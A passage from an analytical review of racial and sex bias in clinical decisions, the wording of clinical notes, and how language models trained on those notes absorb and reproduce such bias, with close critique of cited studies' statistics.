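None of these differences is statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a gap of the size seen in records. *Influence of Race on Inpatient Treatment Intensity at the End of Life* reports that 37.7% of Black patients who died had an intensive procedure in their final hospital stay, compared with 31.1% of other patients. That gap of 6.6 percentage points is about the same as the simulation's gap in intensive-care admissions, which was a difference of two doctors. If each doctor saw only one patient, researchers would need about 800 doctors in each group for an 80% chance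 of detecting a gap that size. Showing every doctor both patients reduces the number needed, but it is still far more than 33. Results from so few doctors are also unstable. In the doctors' first encounters alone, one of 15 intubated the Black patient and four of 17 intubated the White patient, the reverse of the pattern in the table.

The doctors did expect Black and White patients to want different treatment. Afterwards they estimated that 51% of Black patients and 60% of White patients in this condition would want a DNR order, and that 43% and 34%, respectively, would want a ventilator to gain a week of life. Barnato recalled on GeriPal that in an actual survey, about 30% of Black patients and 20% of White patients would accept a ventilator to live longer. The questions differed, but the doctors seem to have estimated the racial difference well while overestimating how much treatment both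 groups wanted. Most of the doctors asked their patient about treatment preferences, which may be why their beliefs about the group had no clear effect.

In Medical Xpress' *New study suggests race might not influence life-sustaining treatment decisions* (2011), Barnato suggests that the null result may also have occurred because the scenario separated race from class, religion, trust and earlier planning. In a contraception experiment described in the review *Implicit bias in healthcare professionals*, 524 clinicians were more likely to recommend an intrauterine device to poorer Black and Latina women than to poorer White women, but race made no difference among better-off women. Giving every patient the same job and insurance could hide a bias of this kind.

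### Similar words, different body language

As Barnato and a colleague, Deepika Mohan, ran the two simulation rooms side by side, they noticed that doctors with the Black patient stood farther away, kept their arms crossed, did not touch the patient, and looked more at the nurse or the monitor. The team then asked a junior doctor, who did not know the hypothesis, to code the videos for touch, distance and posture.

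Elliott and colleagues published the analysis in 2016. A press release from UPMC (2016), the University of Pittsburgh's medical centre, describes it as a small trial in which doctors gave seriously ill Black patients less compassionate nonverbal cues. What the doctors said differed little by the patient's race, which Barnato attributes to a standard speech that doctors give everyone in such emergencies. Only two of the doctors were Black, too few to show whether the doctor's own race mattered.

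The coder could see each patient's race on the video, and the researchers had first noticed the pattern in the same encounters they later measured. A new group of doctors would provide a stronger test. Evidence from ordinary appointments is mixed. *Non-verbal communication between primary care physicians and older patients* found that White doctors behaved no differently with Black and White patients, while Black doctors with Black patients smiled more, touched more and held a more open posture than other pairs. Perhaps discomfort shows only in an emergency with a stranger, or perhaps Black patients with White doctors mainly miss out on the extra warmth a Black doctor would have shown them.

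### False beliefs and ratings of pain

*Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) tested whether trainees who hold false beliefs about biology also underrate Black patients' pain. The researchers recruited 418 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) and analysed the 222 who completed the study and were White, American-born native English speakers. Each trainee read two cases, a broken ankle and a kidney stone, in which one patient was Black and the other White. They rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a drug. The researchers counted opioids as correct because at least eight of ten experienced doctors had chosen one for each case.

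The trainees also judged 11 false statements, including claims that Black people have thicker skin and less sensitive nerve endings. *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* later used the same setup to test GPT-4 and Gemini Pro.

Across all the trainees, the patient's race made no clear difference to pain ratings or treatment, so the conclusion depends on how the ratings varied with false belief. Trainees one standard deviation above the average in false belief rated the Black patient's pain 0.45 points lower than the White patient's, while those one standard deviation below rated it 0.48 points higher. The first group was also 15 percentage points less likely to choose the right drug for the Black patient than for the White patient. The second group showed no clear difference.

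The often-cited finding that half of the trainees endorsed at least one false statement includes anyone who marked a single statement as "possibly" true. On a scale from 1 (definitely untrue) to 6 (definitely true), the average was 1.97. A trainee one standard deviation higher scored 2.70, between "probably untrue" and "possibly untrue", so the "high belief" result describes people who, on the whole, doubted the statements. Only one of the 28 residents and none of the 59 third-year students endorsed the claim about nerve endings, though a quarter of residents thought that Black people's skin might be thicker.

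The link between belief and pain ratings is fairly robust, but the link between belief and treatment is less so. For treatment, the p-value was 0.018 in the main analysis, which treated a right-or-wrong answer as a continuous score, but 0.061 and 0.054 in two standard models for yes-or-no outcomes. Hoffman and colleagues also did not assign beliefs at random, so some other attitude that goes with them could be responsible. Oddly, trainees with more false beliefs rated the White patient's pain higher than other trainees did, but rated the Black patient's pain about the same.

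### Null results and reviews

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether race changes clinicians' decisions. *The use of experimental vignette studies to identify drivers of variations*, a review, includes one in which a patient's race and sex did not affect whether doctors suspected drug-seeking. In another, 321 psychiatrists were no more likely to diagnose depression in patients of one race or sex than another.

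Bias may also be concentrated in some clinicians. In *Implicit Bias among Physicians and its Prediction of Thrombolysis Decisions*, 287 residents read about a heart patient who was either Black or White. Those with a stronger unconscious preference for White people, measured by reaction times, were more likely to give a clot-dissolving drug to the White patient and to withhold it from the Black patient. Hoffman and colleagues regard this result as an exception because racial attitudes had not predicted decisions about pain in earlier research.

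A more specific explanation is that doctors expect some patients to follow advice less reliably than others. *Unconscious Bias among Health Professionals* describes doctors who expected Black patients to take an HIV-prevention drug less reliably and were less willing to discuss it with them. Stating in a vignette that the patient always takes their medicine would remove this cause of unequal care.

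Meidert, Höglinger and colleagues (2025), in *Unconscious bias in students of health professions*, analysed responses from 422 students of nursing, physiotherapy and related subjects in Switzerland. Changing a patient's gender or giving them a foreign-sounding name made no difference to how willing students said they were to help. The experiment did not vary race or ask about treatment, and only about a fifth of the students invited took part, so it is weak evidence about doctors in an American emergency department.

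### Guessing the purpose

Participants who realise that an experiment is about race can adjust their answers. Schulman and colleagues reduced this risk by showing each doctor only one patient. Hoffman and colleagues gave every trainee one Black and one White patient, stated their races and used names such as Darnell and Connor. Some trainees may have guessed the study's purpose, and Hoffman and colleagues suggest that those who rated the Black patient's pain higher could have been compensating for known disparities. If so, the study may understate bias in everyday care.

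Short cases also leave out fatigue, interruptions and any history between doctor and patient. One remedy is to send actors into real clinics. *The social and behavioral influences (SBI) study* describes a plan to send Black and White actors, posing as patients with advanced cancer, to 91 doctors. According to *Is physician implicit bias associated with differences in care by patient race*, the doctors agreed beforehand to two unannounced visits and a hidden recording, so they knew that an actor would come but not when. This method works for cancer pain in a consulting room, but an actor can't simulate a cardiac arrest on a ward.

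### Whether bias is large enough to explain the records

In heart care, the racial gaps in the experiment and in medical records are similar in size. Schulman and colleagues' doctors referred Black patients 6 percentage points less often than White patients, and national records show a gap of about 8 points in artery-opening procedures after a STEMI. But these are different procedures, and the gap in the experiment came entirely from Black women. California Healthline's *Doctor's Race Unrelated to Disparities in Cardiac Care* reports that, in patient records, Black heart attack patients had fewer catheterisations whatever the race of their doctor. Prejudice among White doctors alone would not produce that pattern, but Black doctors may share the same assumptions or work under the same constraints.

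Hoffman and colleagues' figures imply that a trainee with average beliefs would choose the right pain drug for the Black patient about 4 or 5 percentage points less often than for the white patient, though this difference could be due to chance. The gap in opioid prescribing in American emergency departments was 8 points. The comparison is rough because both of the trainees' cases included test results that explained the pain, while the national figure covers all kinds of pain.

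Small biases can also compound when treatment depends on several people. If a Black patient were 0.93 times as likely as a White patient to get through each of three steps, the Black patient would be about 0.8 times as likely to get through all three. Bias of the size Schulman and colleagues measured could therefore produce a large gap if the clinicians at each step were biased in the same direction.

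None of these experiments measured DNR orders, so the size of any bias in writing them is unknown. Barnato's simulation could also have missed an important cause of the gap, because the actors had fixed instructions about what to refuse. A real patient may decide during the conversation, and a doctor who stands at the door with crossed arms may make a DNR order sound like abandonment. If the patient then asks for CPR and the doctor respects the request, the hospital will record it as the patient's preference, even though the doctor's behavior helped to shape it.

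## Race and sex in the wording of clinical notes

Language models learn from the notes that doctors and nurses write after seeing a patient, without access to the doctor's posture or tone at the bedside. Differences in care can reach those notes in four ways.

| Route into the notes | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff record what they did | One patient's notes list morphine, another's paracetamol | Follows from the gaps in treatment records |
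| Staff choose words for the patient | "Refused the drug" or "could not afford the drug" | Direct, from several large collections of notes |
| Staff leave something out | Nobody mentions a bruise on dark skin | Indirect |
| Some people have few notes or none | A dying patient never reaches hospital | Counts of notes, but no test of the cause |

### Negative words and Black patients

Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, searched 40,113 notes about 18,459 patients at a Chicago medical centre for 15 descriptors, including "refused", "noncompliant" and "agitated". Because "non-compliant" may also describe a medical balloon, the researchers labelled 6,818 sentences by hand and trained a classifier to recognise when a word criticised the patient.

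At least one negative descriptor appeared in the notes of 11.3% of Black patients and 3.9% of White patients. After adjustment for age, sex, insurance, other illnesses and type of visit, the odds ratio for Black compared with White patients was 2.54 (confidence interval 1.99 to 3.24). Excluding patients with delirium, substance use or psychiatric diagnoses raised the odds ratio to 2.88, so those conditions do not explain the gap.

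Some of these descriptions may be accurate, even if "noncompliant", the label behind one of Boag and colleagues' mistrust scores, omits the patient's reasons. Sun and colleagues could not check the notes against what patients did, so the gap may reflect differences in behaviour, in the words staff use for the same behaviour, or in both. In any of these cases, a model trained on the notes would learn to associate "noncompliant" with Black patients.

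Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, found a much smaller gap in 48,651 admission notes from another academic hospital. Stigmatising language appeared in 2.5% of notes and was 0.67 percentage points more likely in notes about Black patients than in notes about White patients. They give no overall odds ratio, but these figures imply one of roughly 1.3. The gap was wider among patients with diabetes (2.11 points) or substance use disorders (2.16 points). Differences between individual clinicians explained almost none of the variation, so a few hostile writers do not account for it.

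The 2.5% is hard to reconcile with the paper's word counts. Its list of stigmatising terms includes "failure", which occurs 25,899 times, and "abuse", which occurs 5,768 times. Those counts are far too high if only 1,197 notes contain any listed term. Many uses of "failure" presumably refer to heart or kidney failure. Himmelstein and colleagues must have applied a narrower rule that they do not explain in the main paper, and their racial comparison depends on that rule.

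Estimates of how common stigmatizing language is depend heavily on how it is defined. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites rates of 42.8% to 59.1% across several types of note. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* found expressions of doubt in most of 54,936 admission notes, and more often in notes about Black patients. But doctors have written that patients "deny" or "complain of" symptoms for nearly 200 years, often without intending any judgment of the patient.

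Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, applied a stricter definition to 13 million notes from an American health system. They looked for language that questioned a patient's honesty ("insists", "claims") or ability to give a reliable account ("poor historian"). Only 0.82% of notes contained such language. The adjusted odds of it appearing were 29% higher for Black patients than for White patients, and the odds of praise such as "good historian" were 18% lower. Notes about Asian patients were less likely than notes about White patients to contain doubting language and more likely to contain praise.

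Beach and colleagues found one difference in the opposite direction, with accusations of drug-seeking less common in notes about Black patients than in other notes. Himmelstein and colleagues found the phrase "drug seeking" more common in notes about Black patients, but it occurred only 26 times in their notes, so Beach and colleagues' result is better evidence.

The wording also varies with illness and poverty. In *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease*, Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues (2026) report that patients with sickle cell disease, a painful inherited blood disorder, had 2.46 times the odds of a negative descriptor compared with other Black patients. Their odds were similar to those of patients with opioid use disorder, and the researchers suggest that the stigma may be tied more to opioid use than to race. *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use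 in the Safety Net* examined 93,107 notes from a public health system and found the highest rates of stigmatizing language among patients who had several illnesses, had substance use disorders or were homeless. *Occurrence of Stigmatizing Documentation Among Hospital Medicine Encounters With Opioid-Related Diagnosis Codes* found no link between such language and race, but it covered only 221 hospital stays.

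### Notes about women

In Sun and colleagues' data, women's adjusted odds of receiving negative descriptors were 0.76 times men's, while Himmelstein and colleagues found no clear overall difference between the sexes. The racial gap also appears among women. In maternity records, *A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Negative Patient Descriptors* found higher odds for Black patients than for White patients in five types of note.

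Markowitz (2022), in *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, used software to count words in categories such as emotion and the body in 1.85 million MIMIC-III notes. Notes about women contained more emotion words and fewer body words than notes about men. Markowitz interprets this as a sign that clinicians attend more to women's feelings and less to their physical condition.

The differences are tiny. Negative emotion words made up 1.41% of the words in women's notes and 1.39% in men's. The average note has 271 words, so women's notes contain about one extra negative emotion word in every 18 notes. With this many notes, almost any difference is statistically significant. The software also counts "pain" and "problem" as negative emotion, so a nurse who carefully records a woman's pain adds to the apparent evidence of bias.

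### The effect of loaded wording on readers

Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words Matter* (2018) describes an experiment by Anna Goddu, Mary Catherine Beach and colleagues. They randomly gave 413 medical students and residents one of two notes about the same patient, a 28-year-old Black man with sickle cell disease who came to an emergency department in severe pain. In the neutral note, he has 8 to 10 pain crises a year and usually needs opioids for them. In the other, he is "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently", was hanging out with friends outside McDonald's, and has a girlfriend who lies on the bed with her shoes on.

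The residents also chose the treatment, and they treated pain less aggressively after reading the stigmatising note. Their choices averaged 4.7 on a scale from 2 to 7, compared with 5.3 after the neutral note. Even trainees who recognised the language as stigmatising tended to treat the pain less aggressively. Even if read as medical information, "narcotic dependent" would not justify less pain relief, because dependent patients usually need a larger dose.

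The patient was Black in both versions, so the experiment measured the effect of wording, not race. The notes differed in about 20 places, more than one would expect in a typical real note, so the effect of a single phrase on doctors is unknown.

However, a phrase may reach many readers. Sun and colleagues cite research that found staff typed only 18% of the text in hospital progress notes by hand and imported most of the rest from earlier records. If one doctor writes "noncompliant", the word can therefore recur in the patient's record for years. If a model were trained on that record, each copy would count as a separate observation.

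In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on nine chat models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. They wrote neutral notes for four stigmatised conditions, then rephrased up to 21 passages to express doubt, blame or contempt, without changing vital signs or test results. All nine models chose less intensive care after the rephrasing, and a single stigmatising sentence was enough to alter decisions. The scoring treats more intervention as better, which is reasonable for sickle cell pain but would not be for a dying patient.

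A chat model passes a counterfactual test if it gives the same advice whichever race the prompt states. Such a model could still recommend less care for Black patients in a real hospital, because their notes contain more of this language.

### Recovering race from redacted notes

*Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models could identify a patient's race from nursing notes when race was not given. The patients had described themselves as Black or White. The notes came from MIMIC-III (668,768 notes on 28,032 patients) and Columbia University Medical Center in New York (about 3.6 million notes on 29,807 patients).

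The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict race and inspected the words it relied on most. They then deleted every explicit racial term they found, such as "African-American", "Black", "Caucasian" and "White". They also removed from the Columbia notes area codes, neighbourhoods and hospital names that could indicate race.

The best model combined two methods that count words and ignore their order. It scored 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York on the ranking measure Boag and colleagues used, where 0.5 is chance. It also worked for newborns in intensive care (0.81 and 0.71), so the signal does not depend on how patients speak or behave.

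Some clues to a patient's race were medical, such as sickle cell disease, asthma and high blood pressure, which are more common in Black patients. Others were social, such as "Baptist" for Black patients and "kosher" for White patients. Some were judgements, such as "demanding", which Columbia nurses used in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients. In one test on a Boston note, adding that the family was "loving and caring" changed a model's prediction of the patient's race from Black to White.

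A model can infer race by combining ordinary details. Among married women in the Boston data, the notes mentioned a "husband" for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients, and "family members" for 14% and 22%. If a woman's notes mention family members but no husband, and the two details are independent, the odds that she is Black are multiplied by (22 ÷ 14) × (50 ÷ 36), or about 2.2. If 10% of the married women are Black, the probability that she is Black rises to about 20%. A model can use thousands of other words in the same way.

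### Whether doctors can see it too

Adam and colleagues also asked 42 doctors to guess the race of ten patients from redacted Boston notes. The doctors were right 54% of the time and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. The researchers conclude that human reviewers would probably not notice if a model relied on race.

The survey does not show that models are better than doctors at the same task. The researchers picked four notes that a model classified correctly, four it misclassified and two for which its prediction was uncertain, so the model would have scored about 50% on these ten. The doctors also saw only one note per patient, while the best model used all of a patient's notes, an average of 24 in Boston. But the conclusion about oversight is plausible, since few doctors would read "family members" as a clue to race.

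### From hidden race to unequal pain relief

Adam and colleagues tested whether these clues could lead to unequal treatment by combining real notes from 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults with simulated treatment decisions. They randomly assigned half the patients a condition, such as acute pain, then assigned a treatment, such as pain relief, more often to the White patients with the condition. In one version, 80% of White patients with the condition and 70% of Black patients with it received the treatment. The researchers then trained a model to predict who received the treatment from the redacted notes and whether the patient had the condition.

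A 10-point gap in the training decisions produced a gap of about 3 points in the model's recommendations, and a 30-point gap produced one of nearly 10. Since chance determined who had the condition, only the clues to race in the notes could have caused the gaps in the recommendations. These gaps were probably smaller than those in the training decisions because the model could not infer race perfectly.

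The same proportion of the 8-point gap in opioid prescribing in American emergency departments would be 2 to 3 points. This is only an illustration. Real notes describe the patient's pain, which would give a model better grounds for a recommendation, unless staff describe Black patients' pain less fully.

### Missing details and missing notes

Markowitz found that clinicians paid less attention to pain in notes about Black and Asian patients than in notes about White patients. In Adam and colleagues' data, the words "reddened", "pale" and "bruising" were among the strongest signs that a patient was White, although nurses should record these symptoms in everyone. Nurses may be overlooking them on darker skin. Confirming that would require someone to examine the patients independently, because symptoms a nurse missed would not be in the notes.

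Less is known about which patients have notes at all. Markowitz counted about seven notes on White patients for every one on a Black patient in MIMIC-III, which supplied training text for the model examined in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026). Men account for 57% of the notes, but Black women have more notes than Black men. These totals could reflect who lives near the hospital, who becomes critically ill, who gets an intensive-care bed or how much staff write about each patient. Comparing notes per day for similarly ill patients would isolate the last of these. MIMIC-III has no notes on people who die at home without reaching intensive care.

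### Deleting words as a remedy

Many participants in *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* thought that doctors should leave race out of notes because it is irrelevant to most medical concerns. This could reduce bias among human readers, who often couldn't guess a patient's race without being told. But a model could still infer it from other words. When Adam and colleagues removed the 25 most predictive words for each race as well as explicit mentions of race, their best model's score fell only from 0.83 to 0.73. Deleting more words would remove medical information, since "sickle" and "asthma" are among the words that help predict race.

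Removing information about race from a model is also difficult. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to summarise hospital stays while suppressing clues to race in one of the lists of numbers it computes from each note. A separate classifier then predicted race from that list barely better than chance, but it did substantially better with another list from the same model. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) found that, in a different model, information about gender was concentrated in a small part of the network, while information about race was more spread out.

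Deleting stigmatising words may work better than deleting racial ones. In *Echoes of Biases*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict deaths from MIMIC-III notes. With notes from the first 24 hours of intensive care, removing stigmatising words from the training notes cut the accuracy gap between Black and White patients from 2.97 percentage points to 0.05. But their list includes "narcotics" and "adherence", so deleting these words also discards facts that a doctor might need. Rewriting the notes would preserve more. Huang and colleagues had chat models rephrase stigmatising notes neutrally before choosing treatment, but this helped less than giving the models more time to reason.

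A hospital that takes race out of its notes would still need to record it in a separate field to check whether a model's recommendations differ between Black and White patients.

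## Probes of language models trained on clinical notes

In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) tested whether masked language models associate DNR orders with men. They hid a gender word in a sentence and checked whether mentioning an order made "male" more likely relative to "female". This is still the most direct evidence on whether models learn differences in DNR orders from notes.

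Zhang and colleagues started with SciBERT, a BERT model trained on scientific papers, and trained it further on the notes in MIMIC-III, which let them compare the model before and after the extra training. They chose eight topics on which earlier research had found unequal treatment, including heart disease, HIV, painkillers and DNR orders. For each topic they adapted sentences from real notes, varying the wording to cover different doctors' shorthand. One of the 256 DNR sentences is "[blank] pt is dnr", where the blank is for a gender word and "pt" means patient.

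### The log probability bias score

Raw probabilities can mislead, because a model may prefer male words in every sentence, whatever the subject. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, corrected for this with a score that takes three steps:

1. Hide the gender word but leave the medical phrase visible, and record the probability of "male".
2. Hide the medical phrase as well, and record the probability of "male" again. This is the model's starting tendency.
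3. Divide the probability with the phrase visible by the probability with it hidden, and take the logarithm.

The score is positive if the phrase raises the word's probability, negative if the phrase lowers it, and 0 if the phrase has no effect. Repeating the steps for "female" and subtracting one score from the other shows which gender the model associates more strongly with the phrase.

The pseudocode printed in *Hurtful Words* keeps the medical phrase visible throughout, which would defeat the purpose of the correction. Zhang and colleagues say they used the existing method and describe their scores as adjusted for the starting tendency, so this is most likely a misprint.

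The score also allows a comparison with the training notes. If a model reproduced its notes perfectly, its score for "male" would be the logarithm of the ratio of men's share of patients with DNR orders to men's share of all patients. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals men's DNR rate divided by the overall rate. The overall rate cancels when the score for women is subtracted from the score for men, so the difference would be the logarithm of the ratio of men's DNR rate to women's.

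### Scores for DNR orders

After training on notes, the model's average DNR score was −0.636 for male words and −1.357 for female words. Assuming natural logarithms, the usual default in software, these scores correspond to probability ratios of e^−0.636 ≈ 0.53 and e^−1.357 ≈ 0.26. If "male" and "female" had each started with a probability of 40%, mentioning a DNR order would have cut them to about 21% and 10%. Both fell because other words became more likely, but mentioning the order raised the probability of male words relative to female words by a factor of about 2.

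SciBERT's scores before the extra training were 0.070 and 0.032, a difference that was not statistically significant, so the lean towards men came from training on the notes. The lean was consistent across the 256 sentences, but many of these probably differ by little more than an abbreviation. Zhang and colleagues also report scores for only one trained model, and another training run could produce a larger or smaller gap.

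In the notes themselves, DNR phrases were slightly more common among women. Of the patients whose discharge notes contained a DNR phrase, 51.9% were men and 48.1% were women, while men made up about 56% of the adults in the study's prediction tasks. This suggests that women were about 1.18 times as likely as men to have a DNR phrase in their notes ((48.1 ÷ 44) ÷ (51.9 ÷ 56)), though the comparison is approximate because the two sets of patients differ slightly. The phrase count is also crude, since it would include a note saying that a patient was not DNR. Most large studies of hospital records also find more orders among women. Even with these limitations, the model does not seem to have simply reproduced the pattern in the notes, which would have meant favouring women by a factor of about 1.2 rather than men by a factor of 2.

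Zhang and colleagues attribute the scores to training having shifted the model towards the gender that appears more often in the notes. This explanation is incomplete, because the score is meant to remove any general preference for male words. The explanation also fits the results for the other topics poorly. The last column of this table, calculated from the published scores, shows how strongly each topic favoured male words over female ones.

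| Topic | Men's share of patients with the topic in their notes | Factor favouring male words |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | 64.6% | 6.4 |
| Heart disease | 58.7% | 1.9 |
| Addiction | 57.4% | 1.7 |
| Painkillers | 56.9% | 0.8 (not significant) |
| Diabetes | 56.3% | 2.9 |
| Hypertension | 55.8% | 2.3 |
| DNR orders | 51.9% | 2.1 |
| Mental illness | 48.4% | 1.4 |

The notes had some influence, since HIV had the largest share of male patients and the model's strongest lean towards male words. But men made up almost the same share of hypertension patients as of all patients, so the notes don't explain why the model associated hypertension with men. The model also favoured male words for mental illness, even though most patients with mental illness were women.

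The model seems to have linked medical phrases in general with men. On the logarithmic scale, the gap averages 0.73 across the eight topics and is 0.72 for DNR orders, so the DNR result is weak evidence that the model learned anything about DNR orders in particular.

Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues (2021), in *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories*, found a similar mismatch with another method. They examined a different Clinical BERT and BioWordVec, both trained on MIMIC-III notes. BioWordVec gives each word a fixed list of numbers. They measured whether the numbers for a medical term were closer to those for male or female words. Anxiety and breast cancer were closer to female words, as expected. Depression was closer to male words, although doctors diagnose it more often in women.

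### The missing test of race

Zhang and colleagues included DNR orders because of the racial gap that Shepardson and colleagues had reported in 1999, but they calculated scores only for gender. Their example of racial bias is not about DNR orders, and it comes from SciBERT, the model that had not been trained on hospital notes. Given a sentence about a patient who became "belligerent and violent", SciBERT wrote that the patient was sent to hospital if the sentence included "white" or "caucasian", and to prison if it included "black" or "african american". The result is disturbing, but it comes from one sentence and is not evidence of what models learn from clinical notes.

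No later study appears to have put racial words into the DNR sentences. One difficulty is that notes rarely state a patient's race. Ahsan and Wallace found race stated in only 4.3% of the MIMIC-III discharge summaries they used in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025). Racial words also have other meanings in medicine, as in "white blood cell".

The effect would probably be small, too. A model that exactly copied the 12-hour DNR rates from the registry of cardiac arrest survivors would score about 0.17 lower for "Black" than for "White" (the logarithm of 21.4% ÷ 25.3%). A general tilt as large as the one towards men would hide a gap of that size. Researchers could account for such a tilt by running the same sentences with "full code" in place of "dnr" and comparing the results, since the tilt would affect both.

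### Three ways to measure unequal accuracy

An association between words may have little effect on a model's predictions. Kurita and colleagues tested this with software that used BERT to work out whom a pronoun referred to. The software left female pronouns unmatched more often than male ones, especially on topics that BERT associated with men, but the correlation with BERT's associations was weak (0.207, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

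Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured prediction errors directly, using three kinds of gap between groups. Suppose a model screens 1,000 men, 200 of whom have a disease, and 1,000 women, 100 of whom have it. It correctly flags 160 men and 80 women, and wrongly flags 80 men and 90 women.

| Gap | Share compared between groups | Formula for each group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity gap | All patients whom the model flags | (TP + FP) ÷ N | 240 ÷ 1,000 = 24% | 170 ÷ 1,000 = 17% |
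| Recall gap | Patients with the disease whom the model flags | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% |
| Specificity gap | Patients without the disease whom the model does not flag | TN ÷ (TN + FP) | 720 ÷ 800 = 90% | 810 ÷ 900 = 90% |

True positives (TP) are patients the model flags correctly, and false positives (FP) are those it flags wrongly. False negatives (FN) are the cases it misses, true negatives (TN) are the healthy patients it does not flag, and N is everyone in the group.

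In this example the model is equally accurate for men and women, so the recall and specificity gaps are zero. The parity gap is 7 percentage points because more men have the disease. Closing it would mean missing more sick men or wrongly flagging more healthy women.

Zhang and colleagues prioritize the recall gap because they consider missing a disease usually worse than raising a false alarm. That is less clear when a model predicts DNR orders or death, since staff may limit treatment for a patient the model wrongly flags.

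### Gaps in 57 prediction tasks

Zhang and colleagues used their Clinical BERT to turn each patient's notes into lists of numbers, added the patient's age and three severity scores, and trained small neural networks to make predictions. One task was to predict death in hospital. The other 56 were to identify 25 diseases and three broader categories, each once from all of a patient's notes and once from the first note alone. None was to predict code status.

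The table shows how many tasks had a statistically significant recall gap. With 57 tests, about three would be significant by chance even if the model were equally accurate for everyone, so the last column corrects for this.

| Group | Tasks with a recall gap | Tasks where the gap favoured the group | Gaps left after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| White patients | 4 | 3 | 0 |
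| Black patients | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Hispanic patients | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Asian patients | 8 | 5 | 6 |

The model missed a larger share of women's cases than men's in eight tasks and a larger share of men's in five, a slight imbalance. Six gaps remained after correction, but it is unclear which sex they favoured. According to the appendix, 30% of them favoured men, which is impossible with six tasks, and its figure for the direction of the parity gaps contradicts the main results.

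For race, Zhang and colleagues compared each group with whichever other group differed from it most, which makes a significant gap easier to find. Even so, the result for Hispanic patients is hard to dismiss, because all seven gaps remained significant after correction and all disadvantaged them. The two gaps that remained significant for Black patients also disadvantaged them, but only about 8% of patients in MIMIC-III were Black, so the tests could easily have missed others. For example, if a test group contained 28 Black patients with a disease and the model missed three more of them, its recall would fall by 11 percentage points.

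A recall gap can arise even if the model works equally well on everyone's notes, because it flags patients whose predicted risk is above a fixed cut-off. In a group with less disease, such as younger patients, predicted risks tend to be lower, so more true cases fall below the cut-off. The model then has lower recall for that group but also fewer false alarms. Hispanic patients' results follow this pattern in every task with a significant gap. So do nearly all results for privately insured patients, while patients on Medicare, who are mostly older, show the reverse. Medicare patients had recall gaps in 33 tasks, far more than any racial group, and 85% of these gaps were in their favour.

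Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's recall was lower for women because they more often had several complicated illnesses at once, and lower for Black and Hispanic patients because they had used healthcare less. The researchers did not test either explanation. They also treated hospital billing codes as the correct answers, so a model that missed heart disease in a woman would be scored as correct if her doctors had missed it too.

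### Adversarial debiasing

Zhang and colleagues then tried to remove information about gender from the model using adversarial debiasing. They trained BERT alongside a second network that predicted a patient's gender from BERT's numerical summary of each passage. Each training step adjusted the second network to predict gender better and BERT to make this harder, while BERT kept learning to fill in hidden words.

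The number of tasks with a significant recall gap between men and women fell from 13 to 9, while the number with a parity gap stayed at 25 and the number with a specificity gap at 20. The fall in recall gaps may mean little, because a gap stops counting as significant if it shrinks slightly or its estimate becomes less certain. Applying the same method to language left the number of significant recall gaps between English speakers and others at seven. The number that remained significant after correction for multiple tests rose from one to five.

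The debiasing also did not remove all information about gender. A new classifier trained on the debiased summaries still predicted gender with a ranking accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.92 before debiasing (0.5 is chance), so the second network did not detect information that was still there. Removing all of it might not have been desirable, because a model with no information about gender tends to flag men and women at the same rate, which is wrong for diseases that are more common in one sex.

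### Whether models amplify what is in the notes

In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Kehinde Soetan argues that bias in language models trained on clinical notes comes mainly from "model-internal amplification rather than training data inheritance". If so, correcting the notes would do little to reduce that bias.

Soetan tested another widely used Clinical BERT on 98 sentences from MIMIC-III, inserting descriptions such as "black female" or "white male". Soetan stated the patient's identity and hid a word about behaviour, such as "agitated", "refused" or "requested", whereas Zhang and colleagues had hidden the gender word. Soetan then checked whether the model's probabilities for each word differed in the same direction as the word's frequency in notes about each racial group. For example, "refused" was about twice as common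 in notes about Black patients as in notes about White patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a White man.

Soetan reports that 21 of 32 significant findings (65.6%) went in the opposite direction to the word frequencies. This is not clearly different from chance, since a fair coin tossed 32 times would split at least this unevenly about 11% of the time.

The count of 32 also seems wrong. Soetan's tables list only 17 significant findings, and the 32 appear to include 15 or more comparisons that were not significant. Sixteen of the 17 can be checked against the published word frequencies, and 13 run in the opposite direction. This looks like stronger evidence for Soetan, since coin flips would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time.

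However, the word frequencies seem to come from very few notes. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76% and every rate for Hispanic patients is a multiple of 4.17%, as would happen if there were 21 and 24 notes. The rates for Black patients fit a total of 130 notes. If these totals are right, one more or one fewer note containing the word would reverse the frequency difference in 7 of the 13 cases. For instance, "agreed" would appear in 7 of 130 notes about Black patients (5.4%) and 46 of 890 about White patients (5.2%).

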